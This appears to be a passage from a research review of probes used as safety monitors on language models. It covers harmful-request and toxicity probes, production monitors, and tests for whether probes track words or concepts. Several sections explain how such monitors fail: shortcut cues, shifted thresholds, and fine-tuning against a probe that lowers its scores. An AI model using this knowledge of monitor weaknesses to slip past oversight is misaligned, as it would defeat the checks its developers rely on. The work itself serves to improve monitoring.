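Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last-layer activation at each prompt's last token. They trained each classifier on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each.

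On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% in every combination. Wang and colleagues then tested classifiers on three new datasets. These classifiers had learned the harmless class from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful class from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives their accuracy for five of the 14 combinations.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
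|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

No classifier caught more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in either dataset. Results were not consistently better for larger models, and instruction tuning made little difference. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the classifier caught 33.1% of AdvBench on the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 34.2% on the instruction-tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the classifier did slightly better on the base version.

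Wang and colleagues tested how much of the probes' original accuracy vocabulary could explain by training naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and two- and three-word phrases. Given the same training and test prompts as the probes, these classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and most scored above 0.95. The probes' near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that they detect harmfulness. But Lee and Kondor's test on toxicity showed that a probe doesn't necessarily depend on the words that a word-count classifier uses.

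### Vocabulary, form or dataset?

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the probes respond to harmful content or to the way a request is phrased. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones of similar sound or form and leave the grammar unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" might ask about a "book" instead. The classifiers had learned from the original harmful prompts, and a correct answer on the rewritten ones was "harmless". (One caption in the paper treats high accuracy on the rewrites as the sign of failure, but the results make sense only if "harmless" counts as correct.)

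Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites to change their phrasing and structure while keeping their harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Flagged with original form | Flagged after paraphrase |
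|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

These false alarms suggest that the probe responds to the form of the request, such as "How to make a …", which the rewrites share with the harmful prompts. A probe that responded only to words like "bomb" would not flag a question about making a book. The probe may still be responding to vocabulary, but to words and phrases that don't name any harm, such as "how", "make" and "write a tutorial".

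Some of the rewrites may also be poor examples of harmless text. The instructions to GPT-4o suggest replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", which looks like a spelling mistake. A model may also still associate a strange sentence with the familiar harmful request it resembles. The paraphrases remove both the strangeness and the original form, so either change could explain why the false alarms disappear.

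Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a useful control. If the probes had stopped flagging those prompts too, they would have been relying almost entirely on form. If they had still flagged them, they would have had some information about harm that the rewrites don't reveal.

To test trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts from XSTest, a test suite of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. This is the most direct sign of the false alarms that a word detector would produce, but it has another explanation. Many XSTest prompts are short requests for instructions, and in the earlier experiment, probes often flagged such requests even when the object was harmless. To measure the effect of the trigger word alone, researchers would need to compare each question with a version that lacks it, such as "How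 do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I start a Python process?". If the probes flagged both versions equally often, the trigger word would not explain the false alarms.

A third possibility is that the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A classifier trained to separate either one from Alpaca could do very well by labelling questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. This would explain why the classifiers labelled most of AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist largely of instructions, as harmless and flagged some of the many harmless questions in Dolly.

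The first-layer results support the same suspicion. At this layer, the last token's vector contains little beyond the token's identity, yet classifiers trained on it with BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Whether a prompt ended in a question mark or a full stop might explain much of this accuracy. On AdvBench, the same classifiers caught only 23% to 33% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% to 46% for middle-layer classifiers.

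How a developer should fix the probe depends on which of these three explanations is correct. A probe that relies on the word "bomb" needs harmless training examples containing that word, and one that relies on "How to make a …" needs harmless examples in that form. If the probe has learned to tell two datasets apart, the developer should first collect both classes from more varied sources. Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the rewrites much as the support vector machine did. But all three classifiers were trained on the same kind of narrow data, which could be why they all failed.

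### A missing signal or a misplaced threshold?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flags. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 0% accurate on both and 100% accurate on Dolly. If a new dataset lowers all of a probe's scores by the same amount, the probe can rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still miss all the harmful ones because the old threshold is now too high.

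Wang and colleagues' figures don't include AUROC, which would distinguish the two cases, but they do limit what it could have been. Let t be the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. A flagged harmful prompt always scores above an unflagged harmless one, and an unflagged harmful prompt always scores below a flagged harmless one. Therefore

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

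For the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions, the true positive rate on HarmBench is 0.005 and the false positive rate on Dolly is 0.054, so the AUROC could be anything from about 0.005 to 0.946. The probe may score nearly all Dolly examples above nearly all HarmBench examples, or it may rank the two sets quite well but have a badly placed threshold.

The upper limits for all the combinations lie between 0.83 and 0.95. A probe that ranked the new prompts almost perfectly would exceed these limits, so a shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation, but it could explain a large part of the collapse. A misplaced threshold is also a serious failure in a deployed monitor, but it is much easier to repair than a missing signal.

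Some evidence suggests that the models have the information the classifiers miss. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. It is therefore unlikely that the classifiers failed on AdvBench and HarmBench because the models could not recognise the requests as harmful. However, the comparison covers only the original datasets, where vocabulary is informative. The same accuracy on the harmless rewrites and XSTest would be more convincing, because a model that relied on words would also make mistakes there.

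### Probes in production

Production systems test probes better, because developers train those probes on more varied data. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Cybersecurity is difficult for a monitor that depends on words, because attackers and defenders use mostly the same ones.

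The training data therefore included "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Security experts selected and labelled short ones, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Others were long synthetic conversations about security that never became malicious. Words like "exploit" and "vulnerability" then occur in both malicious and harmless examples, so they are less useful for telling the two apart.

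Kramár and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the scores of individual tokens. The table shows three probes and, for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
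| Attention-trained probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 17.45% | 8.35% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The long prompts, most of them computer code, average more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging scores over so many tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request, so the linear probe misses nearly all such requests. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but then a few suspicious tokens anywhere in a long document can cause a false alarm. The ten-token average is a compromise that requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly together.

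The third probe flagged hard negatives far less often than Wang and colleagues' probes flagged XSTest prompts, although the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable. It still flagged hard negatives almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. The gap was even larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies the text itself. Both kinds of classifier therefore make errors on harmless security questions, and some of these questions may be hard to judge from the text alone. The probe did better than Gemini, but it had been trained on similar hard negatives, while Gemini was given only a prompt. Every probe in the comparison had this training, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

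The threshold also reflects a decision about which errors matter. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold τ that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation datasets:

loss(τ) = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights suit a developer who wants almost no alarms on ordinary use but accepts occasionally flagging a harmless security question. A different developer, such as one whose customers are security teams, could reasonably reverse these priorities and use the same probe with a different threshold.

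Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million prompts, the third probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise nearly 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be correct. So developers often use a probe as a first filter rather than refuse requests based on its score alone. Kramár and colleagues found that sending only the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

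### A low refusal rate can hide errors on one topic

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The second classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

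Cunningham and colleagues measured how the system would have handled real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Less than 1% of the exchanges the probe flagged would therefore have ended in a refusal. The team can set the probe's threshold low because a false alarm at this stage uses some computation but doesn't affect the user.

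The system's refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that an earlier study reported for its predecessor. Part of this difference may come from how the two studies measured refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues report only 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design.

Cunningham and colleagues made the probe less sensitive to single words by training it on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens. Without this averaging, one token with a misleadingly high score could flag an entire text. In deployment, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which has a similar effect and needs less memory.

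Averaging does not help when a text contains many words from one suspicious topic. A chemistry lesson may mention reagents, toxicity and synthesis in every sentence, so all of its 16-token passages could score highly. This may be why the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did when Cunningham and colleagues compared them. The researchers do not give the rates or examine which words or features caused the false alarms.

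A refusal rate for all traffic can hide such errors. If questions about biology and chemistry made up 0.5% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one in ten of those questions. The overall rate also counts justified refusals, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. A developer needs separate figures for the groups of users whose ordinary vocabulary resembles that of harmful requests.

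Cybersecurity researchers are one such group. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also using probes to flag possible hacking misuse of Claude in real time. The company warned that blocking suspicious traffic "will create friction for legitimate research" (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

Some false alarms on harmless topics are deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model's classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% when the other model could answer the questions Fable 5 refused,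 but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this broad filter so that it could release the model before the classifiers were precise enough to separate dangerous biology from the rest. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the training data to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of switches in biology by about 85% in its tests. The company does not say whether these classifiers are probes, so the case is not evidence about how probes fail. But it does show that a monitor may flag a harmless question because its developer chose to be cautious. Researchers should therefore check what a monitor was trained to flag before concluding that it has mistaken a word for a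 concept.

Palit and colleagues traced a toxicity probe's alarms to sparse features, but none of these production studies does the same for its probes. The production studies show that probes can be useful with varied training data, suitable averaging and a second classifier. They don't show whether these probes represent harmful intent or a better mixture of words and forms.

### Training a model against a toxicity probe

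Developers can also use a probe's output to train the model, for example by rewarding replies that get a lower toxicity score. But the model might learn to lower the score without becoming less toxic, and the probe would then stop working as a monitor. If the probe mainly detects swear words, the model might just learn to express the same hostility in politer words.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with Gemma-3-1B, a model without instruction tuning. They gave it toxic online comments to answer and averaged its activations over each reply. A text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They then fitted logistic-regression probes to predict these labels from the activations, using 500 examples per probe.

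In the main experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A probe then chose the least toxic reply as the preferred example for DPO and the most toxic as the rejected one. In a separate run, for comparison, the text classifier chose the examples instead. After training, Wehner and Fritz measured how well probes could still detect toxicity. They tested held-out probes, which they had fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

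| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies to 100 comments | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23 of the 100 replies were toxic, so all three methods reduced toxicity. Toxicity stayed easy to detect after training with probes but, surprisingly, became harder to detect after training on examples the text classifier had chosen.

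Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe uses. But in both versions of DPO, the model learns only from pairs of texts. The probe helps choose the texts but is not part of the training loss, so nothing directly rewards the model for keeping a feature. The difference could also come from the replies that remained toxic. If the text classifier was better at removing obvious abuse, the remaining cases would be subtler and harder for any probe to detect. Chance could also explain the difference, since the researchers ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, and the counts of 11 and 15 toxic replies differ by only four.

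In a second experiment, the probe was part of the training objective. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict toxic comments and added a penalty for activations that the probe considered toxic:

loss = prediction loss + λp

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. In this version, training can change the activations specifically to lower the probe's score. Ordinary training on the toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and with the penalty it still rose to 35%.

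The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 with the penalty, compared with 0.974 for the corresponding probes after ordinary training. New probes reached 0.973, so toxicity was still easy to detect. Wehner and Fritz think the training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless texts but left their order mostly unchanged. If so, a monitor that kept its old threshold would miss toxic texts that it could catch with a lower one. The same may have happened to some of Wang and colleagues' probes on new datasets.

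These results are encouraging for using probes after fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about toxicity without toxic words. The same text classifier provided the labels for the probes and measured the final toxicity. If the classifier relies on offensive vocabulary, a model that replaced "idiot" with "Thinking was never your strong point" would appear less toxic, and probes that passed the reply would be counted as correct. Wehner and Fritz also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO removed the toxic processing inside the model or only its visible result.

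### What should a monitor do with a quoted slur?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My manager called me a [slur]," and asks how to report the incident. The user mentions the slur without using it against anyone. Whether a toxicity monitor should flag this message depends on what the monitor is for.

The operator of a website for young children may want to hide slurs whatever the speaker's purpose, because seeing the word is part of the harm. A word detector suits that task, and it is correct to flag the complaint. If a monitor meant to find users who harass others flags the complaint, it treats the victim as the offender, and a system that suspends accounts automatically could punish the victim for asking for help. A monitor of the chatbot's own replies might need to detect whether the model insults the user, and an accurate quotation in a draft complaint to the employer would not count as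 an insult.

The consequences of an alarm matter as well. Let p be the probability that a message with a given score is abusive, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and passing it an expected cost of pM, so the monitor should flag it if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a message has a 0.3 probability of being toxic. If an alarm only sends the message to a trained moderator, a miss might be five times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging is then 1/6, or about 0.17, and the monitor should flag the message. If an alarm suspends the account, a false alarm might be five times as bad as a miss. The threshold then rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, and the monitor should let the same message pass.

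Changing the threshold can adapt a monitor to the harm each kind of error does, but it can't separate messages that receive the same score. If the slur determines the score, every threshold will flag both the victim's complaint and the manager's original insult, or neither. The developer of a harassment monitor therefore has to decide how to label quotations before training the probe.

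## How to test whether a probe tracks a word or a concept

After deciding how to label quoted slurs, a developer still has to find out whether the probe tracks the labels or just the slurs. Several tests can help, and most are easy to run, but a word detector can pass almost any one of them, and a good concept detector can fail some.

### A bag-of-words baseline

The simplest test is to train a second classifier on the words alone, with the same texts, labels and split as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

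*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares word counts with probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On responses by Gemma-3-12B, word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were better by 0.03 to 0.08. The paper concludes that Llama's activations hold some structure that the text alone does not reveal. But the word-count baseline used only the responses, and the activations can also carry information from the user's message, which may explain part of the gap.

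The comparison is more informative when both classes contain the same alarming words. XSTest pairs its harmless questions about "killing" processes with unsafe prompts that use similar vocabulary. Tsatsos found that the best text-only classifier scored 0.728 on XSTest, while probes on four model families scored 0.878 to 0.931. The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are built differently. On that dataset, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

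A baseline also needs to be trained on as many labels as the probe. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity data, the AUROC from words alone was 0.668 with 25 labelled texts, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who trained the baseline on only 25 texts would have greatly overestimated what the activations add.

A strong word-count baseline doesn't prove that the probe itself relies on words, so it helps to compare the two classifiers' predictions on each text. If the probe makes the same mistakes as the baseline, it is probably using the same cues.

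### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers discussed here. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

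selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's high control score shows how easily it memorises words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

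Researchers still use the method. Li and Subramani found that their classifiers learned random labels about as well as real dictionary forms, but had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the same control to sparse features.

There are two main objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets a single random tag, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the method least able to learn the task by itself. If activations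 make word identity easy to read, any probe can easily memorise the labels.

For toxicity, a more basic problem is that a word detector can be highly selective. Insulting words have similar vectors, so a single direction can separate them from other words, but no single direction fits arbitrary labels for thousands of words. High selectivity therefore shows that the probe found a real pattern, but that pattern may be one of vocabulary.

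A control built around the suspected shortcut avoids this. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, an advantage that position cannot explain.

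The same design would work for words. A researcher would shuffle the labels "toxic" and "harmless" among all texts that contain "idiot", then do the same for every other trigger word. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only how often each word occurs in toxic texts, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something else in the text. Each word must appear in both toxic and harmless texts, because shuffling changes nothing if, for example, every text with "idiot" is toxic.

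### The four-cell test

The most direct test scores the probe separately on texts with and without the word, and with and without the concept. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A toxicity probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on mixed data, in which 90% of the insults and 10% of the harmless texts contain an insulting word. Its average scores are:

| | Insult | No insult |
|---|---|---|
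| Insulting word present | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Insulting word absent | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Within each cell, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC compares every insult with every harmless text, and these comparisons fall into four groups:

| Insult | Compared with harmless text | Share of comparisons | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the word | without the word | 81% | 0.98 |
| with the word | with the word | 9% | 0.84 |
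| without the word | without the word | 9% | 0.84 |
| without the word | with the word | 1% | 0.44 |

The weighted average is 0.95. The probe does slightly worse than chance in the last row, the only one where word and concept point in opposite directions. That row makes up 1% of the comparisons, so the poor result barely shows in the mixed data.

To find how much of the score follows the word, we compare cells that differ only in the word and average the two differences. We then do the same for the concept. With s₁₀ as the average score when the word is present and the concept absent, and so on:

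word effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₀₁) + (s₁₀ − s₀₀)] = ½[(3.0 − 1.4) + (1.6 − 0.0)] = 1.6

concept effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₁₀) + (s₀₁ − s₀₀)] = ½[(3.0 − 1.6) + (1.4 − 0.0)] = 1.4

word share = 1.6 / (1.6 + 1.4) = 53%

An AUROC near 0.5 where word and concept disagree therefore means the two have about equal influence. A pure word detector with an effect of 3.0 would have an AUROC of only 0.02 in those cases (the last row), but still 0.89 on the mixed data. A pure concept detector with the same effect would score 0.98 on both.

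The word share can mislead when the effects of the word and the concept aren't additive. Suppose a probe scores 3.0 for insults that contain an insulting word and zero in the other three cells. Its word share is 50%, yet it never flags a harmless mention and misses every insult without the word. Researchers should report all four averages. The texts in the four cells should also be similar in length and register, or those will affect the differences between cells too.

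### Matched pairs

A probe can be tested on matched pairs of texts that differ as little as possible. Some pairs keep the words but change the meaning, and a probe that detects only words gives both versions nearly the same score. Other pairs keep the meaning but change the words, as when "You are an idiot" becomes "Thinking was never your strong point". A word detector's score drops on the paraphrase, but such a drop is harder to interpret because the paraphrase may also be a milder insult.

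Pairing can reintroduce the confound, because a probe fitted to the pairs learns to detect the edit. If every edit deletes a swear word, as many in ParaDetox do, the probe learns to detect swear words. Negation has the same weakness. If every harmless version comes from adding "nobody", the probe can learn that "nobody" means harmless.

The solution is to make each edit work in both directions:

| Insult | No insult |
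|---|---|
| "Everybody thinks you are an idiot." | "Nobody thinks you are an idiot." |
| "Nobody thinks you are clever." | "Everybody thinks you are clever." |

Each of the words "everybody", "nobody", "idiot" and "clever" now occurs once on each side. A classifier that adds up word scores will rank exactly two of the four insult–harmless pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, whatever scores it gives the words. If a probe does better on many such sets, it must be using combinations of words. It may still handle only this construction, so the sets should also include quotation, conditionals and other ways to change the meaning.

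Without such a design, vocabulary is hard to balance completely. Lee and Kondor built test sets in which positive and negative texts have similar vocabularies, and used them to score their word baseline and the probes they had transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Concept | Words: standard test | Words: matched test | Probe: standard test | Probe: matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.706 | 0.951 | 0.852 |
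| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.934 | 0.778 |

The matching was meant to eliminate lexical shortcuts, but the word baseline stayed well above 0.5 on all three concepts and hardly changed on sentiment. The toxicity probe lost about 10 points. In contrast, the same probe improved slightly when Lee and Kondor removed all texts that contained the 50 most predictive words, possibly because this also removed harmless texts with alarming words, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

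### Keyword-free text

Keyword-free text therefore covers only the bottom row of the four-cell table. A detector of the excluded words performs at chance on it, so the test is good at revealing missed insults but cannot reveal false alarms on harmless uses of a word. The text also still contains any words that nobody thought to exclude. In Keeman's AIPsy-Affect, for example, a simple sentiment lexicon still partly separated the two halves. Researchers should therefore rerun the word baseline on the keyword-free texts.

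Another drawback of filtering an existing dataset is that it may leave few positive examples. For a fourth concept, content moderation, Lee and Kondor's probe scored 0.907 after the keywords were removed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.0.

Plotting the score word by word can help find the remaining cues. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) did this for concepts such as ambition, averaging the scores of a probe on Llama-3-8B over 50 stories. The probe's output rose above 0.5 in sentences that expressed the concept and fell below it in the others, which the paper takes as support for the probe detecting more than a bag of words. But sentences about ambition also tend to contain words associated with ambition, and an average over 50 stories can hide sudden jumps at single words, so plots of individual stories would be more informative.

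### Word families held out of training

A random split usually puts the same words in the training and test sets. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a control probe can then score highly on the test set by memorising word identities. Splitting by exact token isn't enough to prevent this. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a model's vocabulary for categories of meaning, points out that "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it can fall on different sides of a random split, and it repeats its analysis with all variants of a word on the same side.

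A researcher could test a toxicity probe by removing every text that contains "idiot", "idiots" or "idiotic" from the training set, then running the probe on those texts, both hostile and harmless. A probe that had learned only a list of insults from the training set would fail to detect the removed ones.

A probe can pass a test on held-out words without tracking a concept, because a new insult such as "cretin" can get a high score just from its similarity to "idiot". Similarity helps less when the held-out words come from a more distant group. The two main features that Palit and colleagues found suggest training on swear words and testing on insults to intelligence. Even then, a probe that passes might be tracking a general direction for offensive vocabulary. Detecting this requires harmless uses of the held-out words, because such a direction would give them high scores too.

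### Transfer to another language

If a probe fitted only to English texts also works in Turkish, it must depend on something that the model represents similarly in both languages, because it cannot have memorised Turkish swear words.

*Qwen-Scope* found that some sparse features for toxicity are shared across languages, particularly in the middle layers, and that features found in English help detect toxicity in other languages. The overlap was largest between related languages, especially European ones, and much smaller between distant ones. The features are therefore not tied to English spelling, but they still depend partly on the language.

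A probe that transfers between languages could still be tracking vocabulary. A multilingual model learns that "idiot" and its translations occur in similar contexts, so a feature for insulting words in any language would transfer well. Related languages also share many words and word parts. Translating all four cells would show whether the probe tracks words or the concept, because a cross-lingual word feature would still flag the translation of "Nobody thinks you are an idiot".

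The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fitted harmfulness probes to English prompts and tested them on other languages. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the probes transferred worse to languages with fewer resources, a weakness that easy harmless prompts had hidden. In English, the best layer was in the early to middle part of the model with easy harmless prompts and much later with hard ones. The paper's interpretation is that meaning takes more computation than a surface cue. That is plausible, but the location of the best layer means little if many layers score almost perfectly with easy prompts.

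A probe may fail to transfer to another language because the model processes that language poorly or because the translation lost the insult, so the failure doesn't prove that the probe detects English words.

### Removing the lexical features

A researcher who knows which sparse features represent offensive words can remove them during the forward pass and score the texts again. AUROC is a better measure of the effect than the average score, which Palit and colleagues report, because a uniform drop in scores lowers the average but leaves the classes as well separated as before.

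After removing features related to offensive words from the activations, researchers can either keep the original probe or fit a new one. Keeping the original probe shows how much it depends on the removed features. Fitting a new probe to the altered activations shows whether the model still contains other information about toxicity. Both versions need a control that removes equally active features unrelated to offensive words.

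A model has to recognise "idiot" before it can work out that "You are an idiot" is an insult, so removing an early word feature also removes input that later concept features need. A large drop in the probe's score on that sentence therefore would not show that the probe is a word detector. Insults without offensive words make a better test. If their scores hardly change while those of explicit insults fall sharply, the probe has at least two sources of information. If explicit insults keep their scores, the removed features may be unimportant, or others may have replaced them. The test also misses features that the transcoder merges or omits, a limitation that Palit and colleagues acknowledge.

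### Training on toxic text without toxic words

The same idea can be used to change a classifier. In *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a toxicity classifier relies on particular words, then trained it on toxic text that lacked those words. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small transformer, fine-tuned on online comments, so the study did not test probes on a frozen model.

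The classifier made 232 errors on 10,000 test comments. A language model named the words it considered responsible, and Garg and colleagues grouped the 786 resulting words into sets of related terms. For each set T they calculated

alignment(T, concept) = average of |CG| over all comments that contain a word from T

The concept gradient (CG) estimates how much the toxicity output would change if a concept such as "insult" became slightly stronger. The first set was most closely aligned with "insult". But in the set related to threats, "threat" ranked third, behind "insult" and "obscene". Garg and colleagues attribute this to comments that contain several kinds of abuse. The measure therefore describes the comments in which a word occurs and cannot isolate the word's own contribution. It also averages over correct and incorrect classifications, so a high value does not show that the words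 caused the errors.

The training experiment used 4,000 comments, half of them toxic, and 200 test texts from another source. It then added 1,000 generated toxic sentences, such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener," that avoided the words in the first set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.98% | 87.99% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 9 | 15 |
| Toxic texts missed | 9 | 9 |

Total errors rose from 18 to 24 after the data was added, according to Garg and colleagues' own counts, although they write that the added data reduced the total. Three harmless texts with strong words were classified correctly after the change, including "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team". At least nine other harmless texts must therefore have become false alarms. The test set is small enough that the overall difference could be due to chance, though F1 also fell slightly in cross-validation,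 from 85.60% to 84.37%.

The design makes more false alarms likely. Adding only toxic examples raised their share of the training data from 50% to 60%, which encourages a classifier to flag more comments. It also left the link between word and label mostly intact. For example, if "idiot" occurs in 600 of the 2,000 original toxic comments and in none of the harmless ones, the addition lowers its frequency among toxic comments from 30% to 20%, but every training comment that contains it is still toxic.

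Adding harmless texts that contain the word would weaken that link directly. Garg and colleagues decided against this because they consider explicit toxic words inherently toxic, but their own example about the Bulls contradicts that view. A better experiment would train on all four cells and report test errors for each. It would also take the toxic and harmless additions from the same source, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising generated text.

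### Does the model use what the probe reads?

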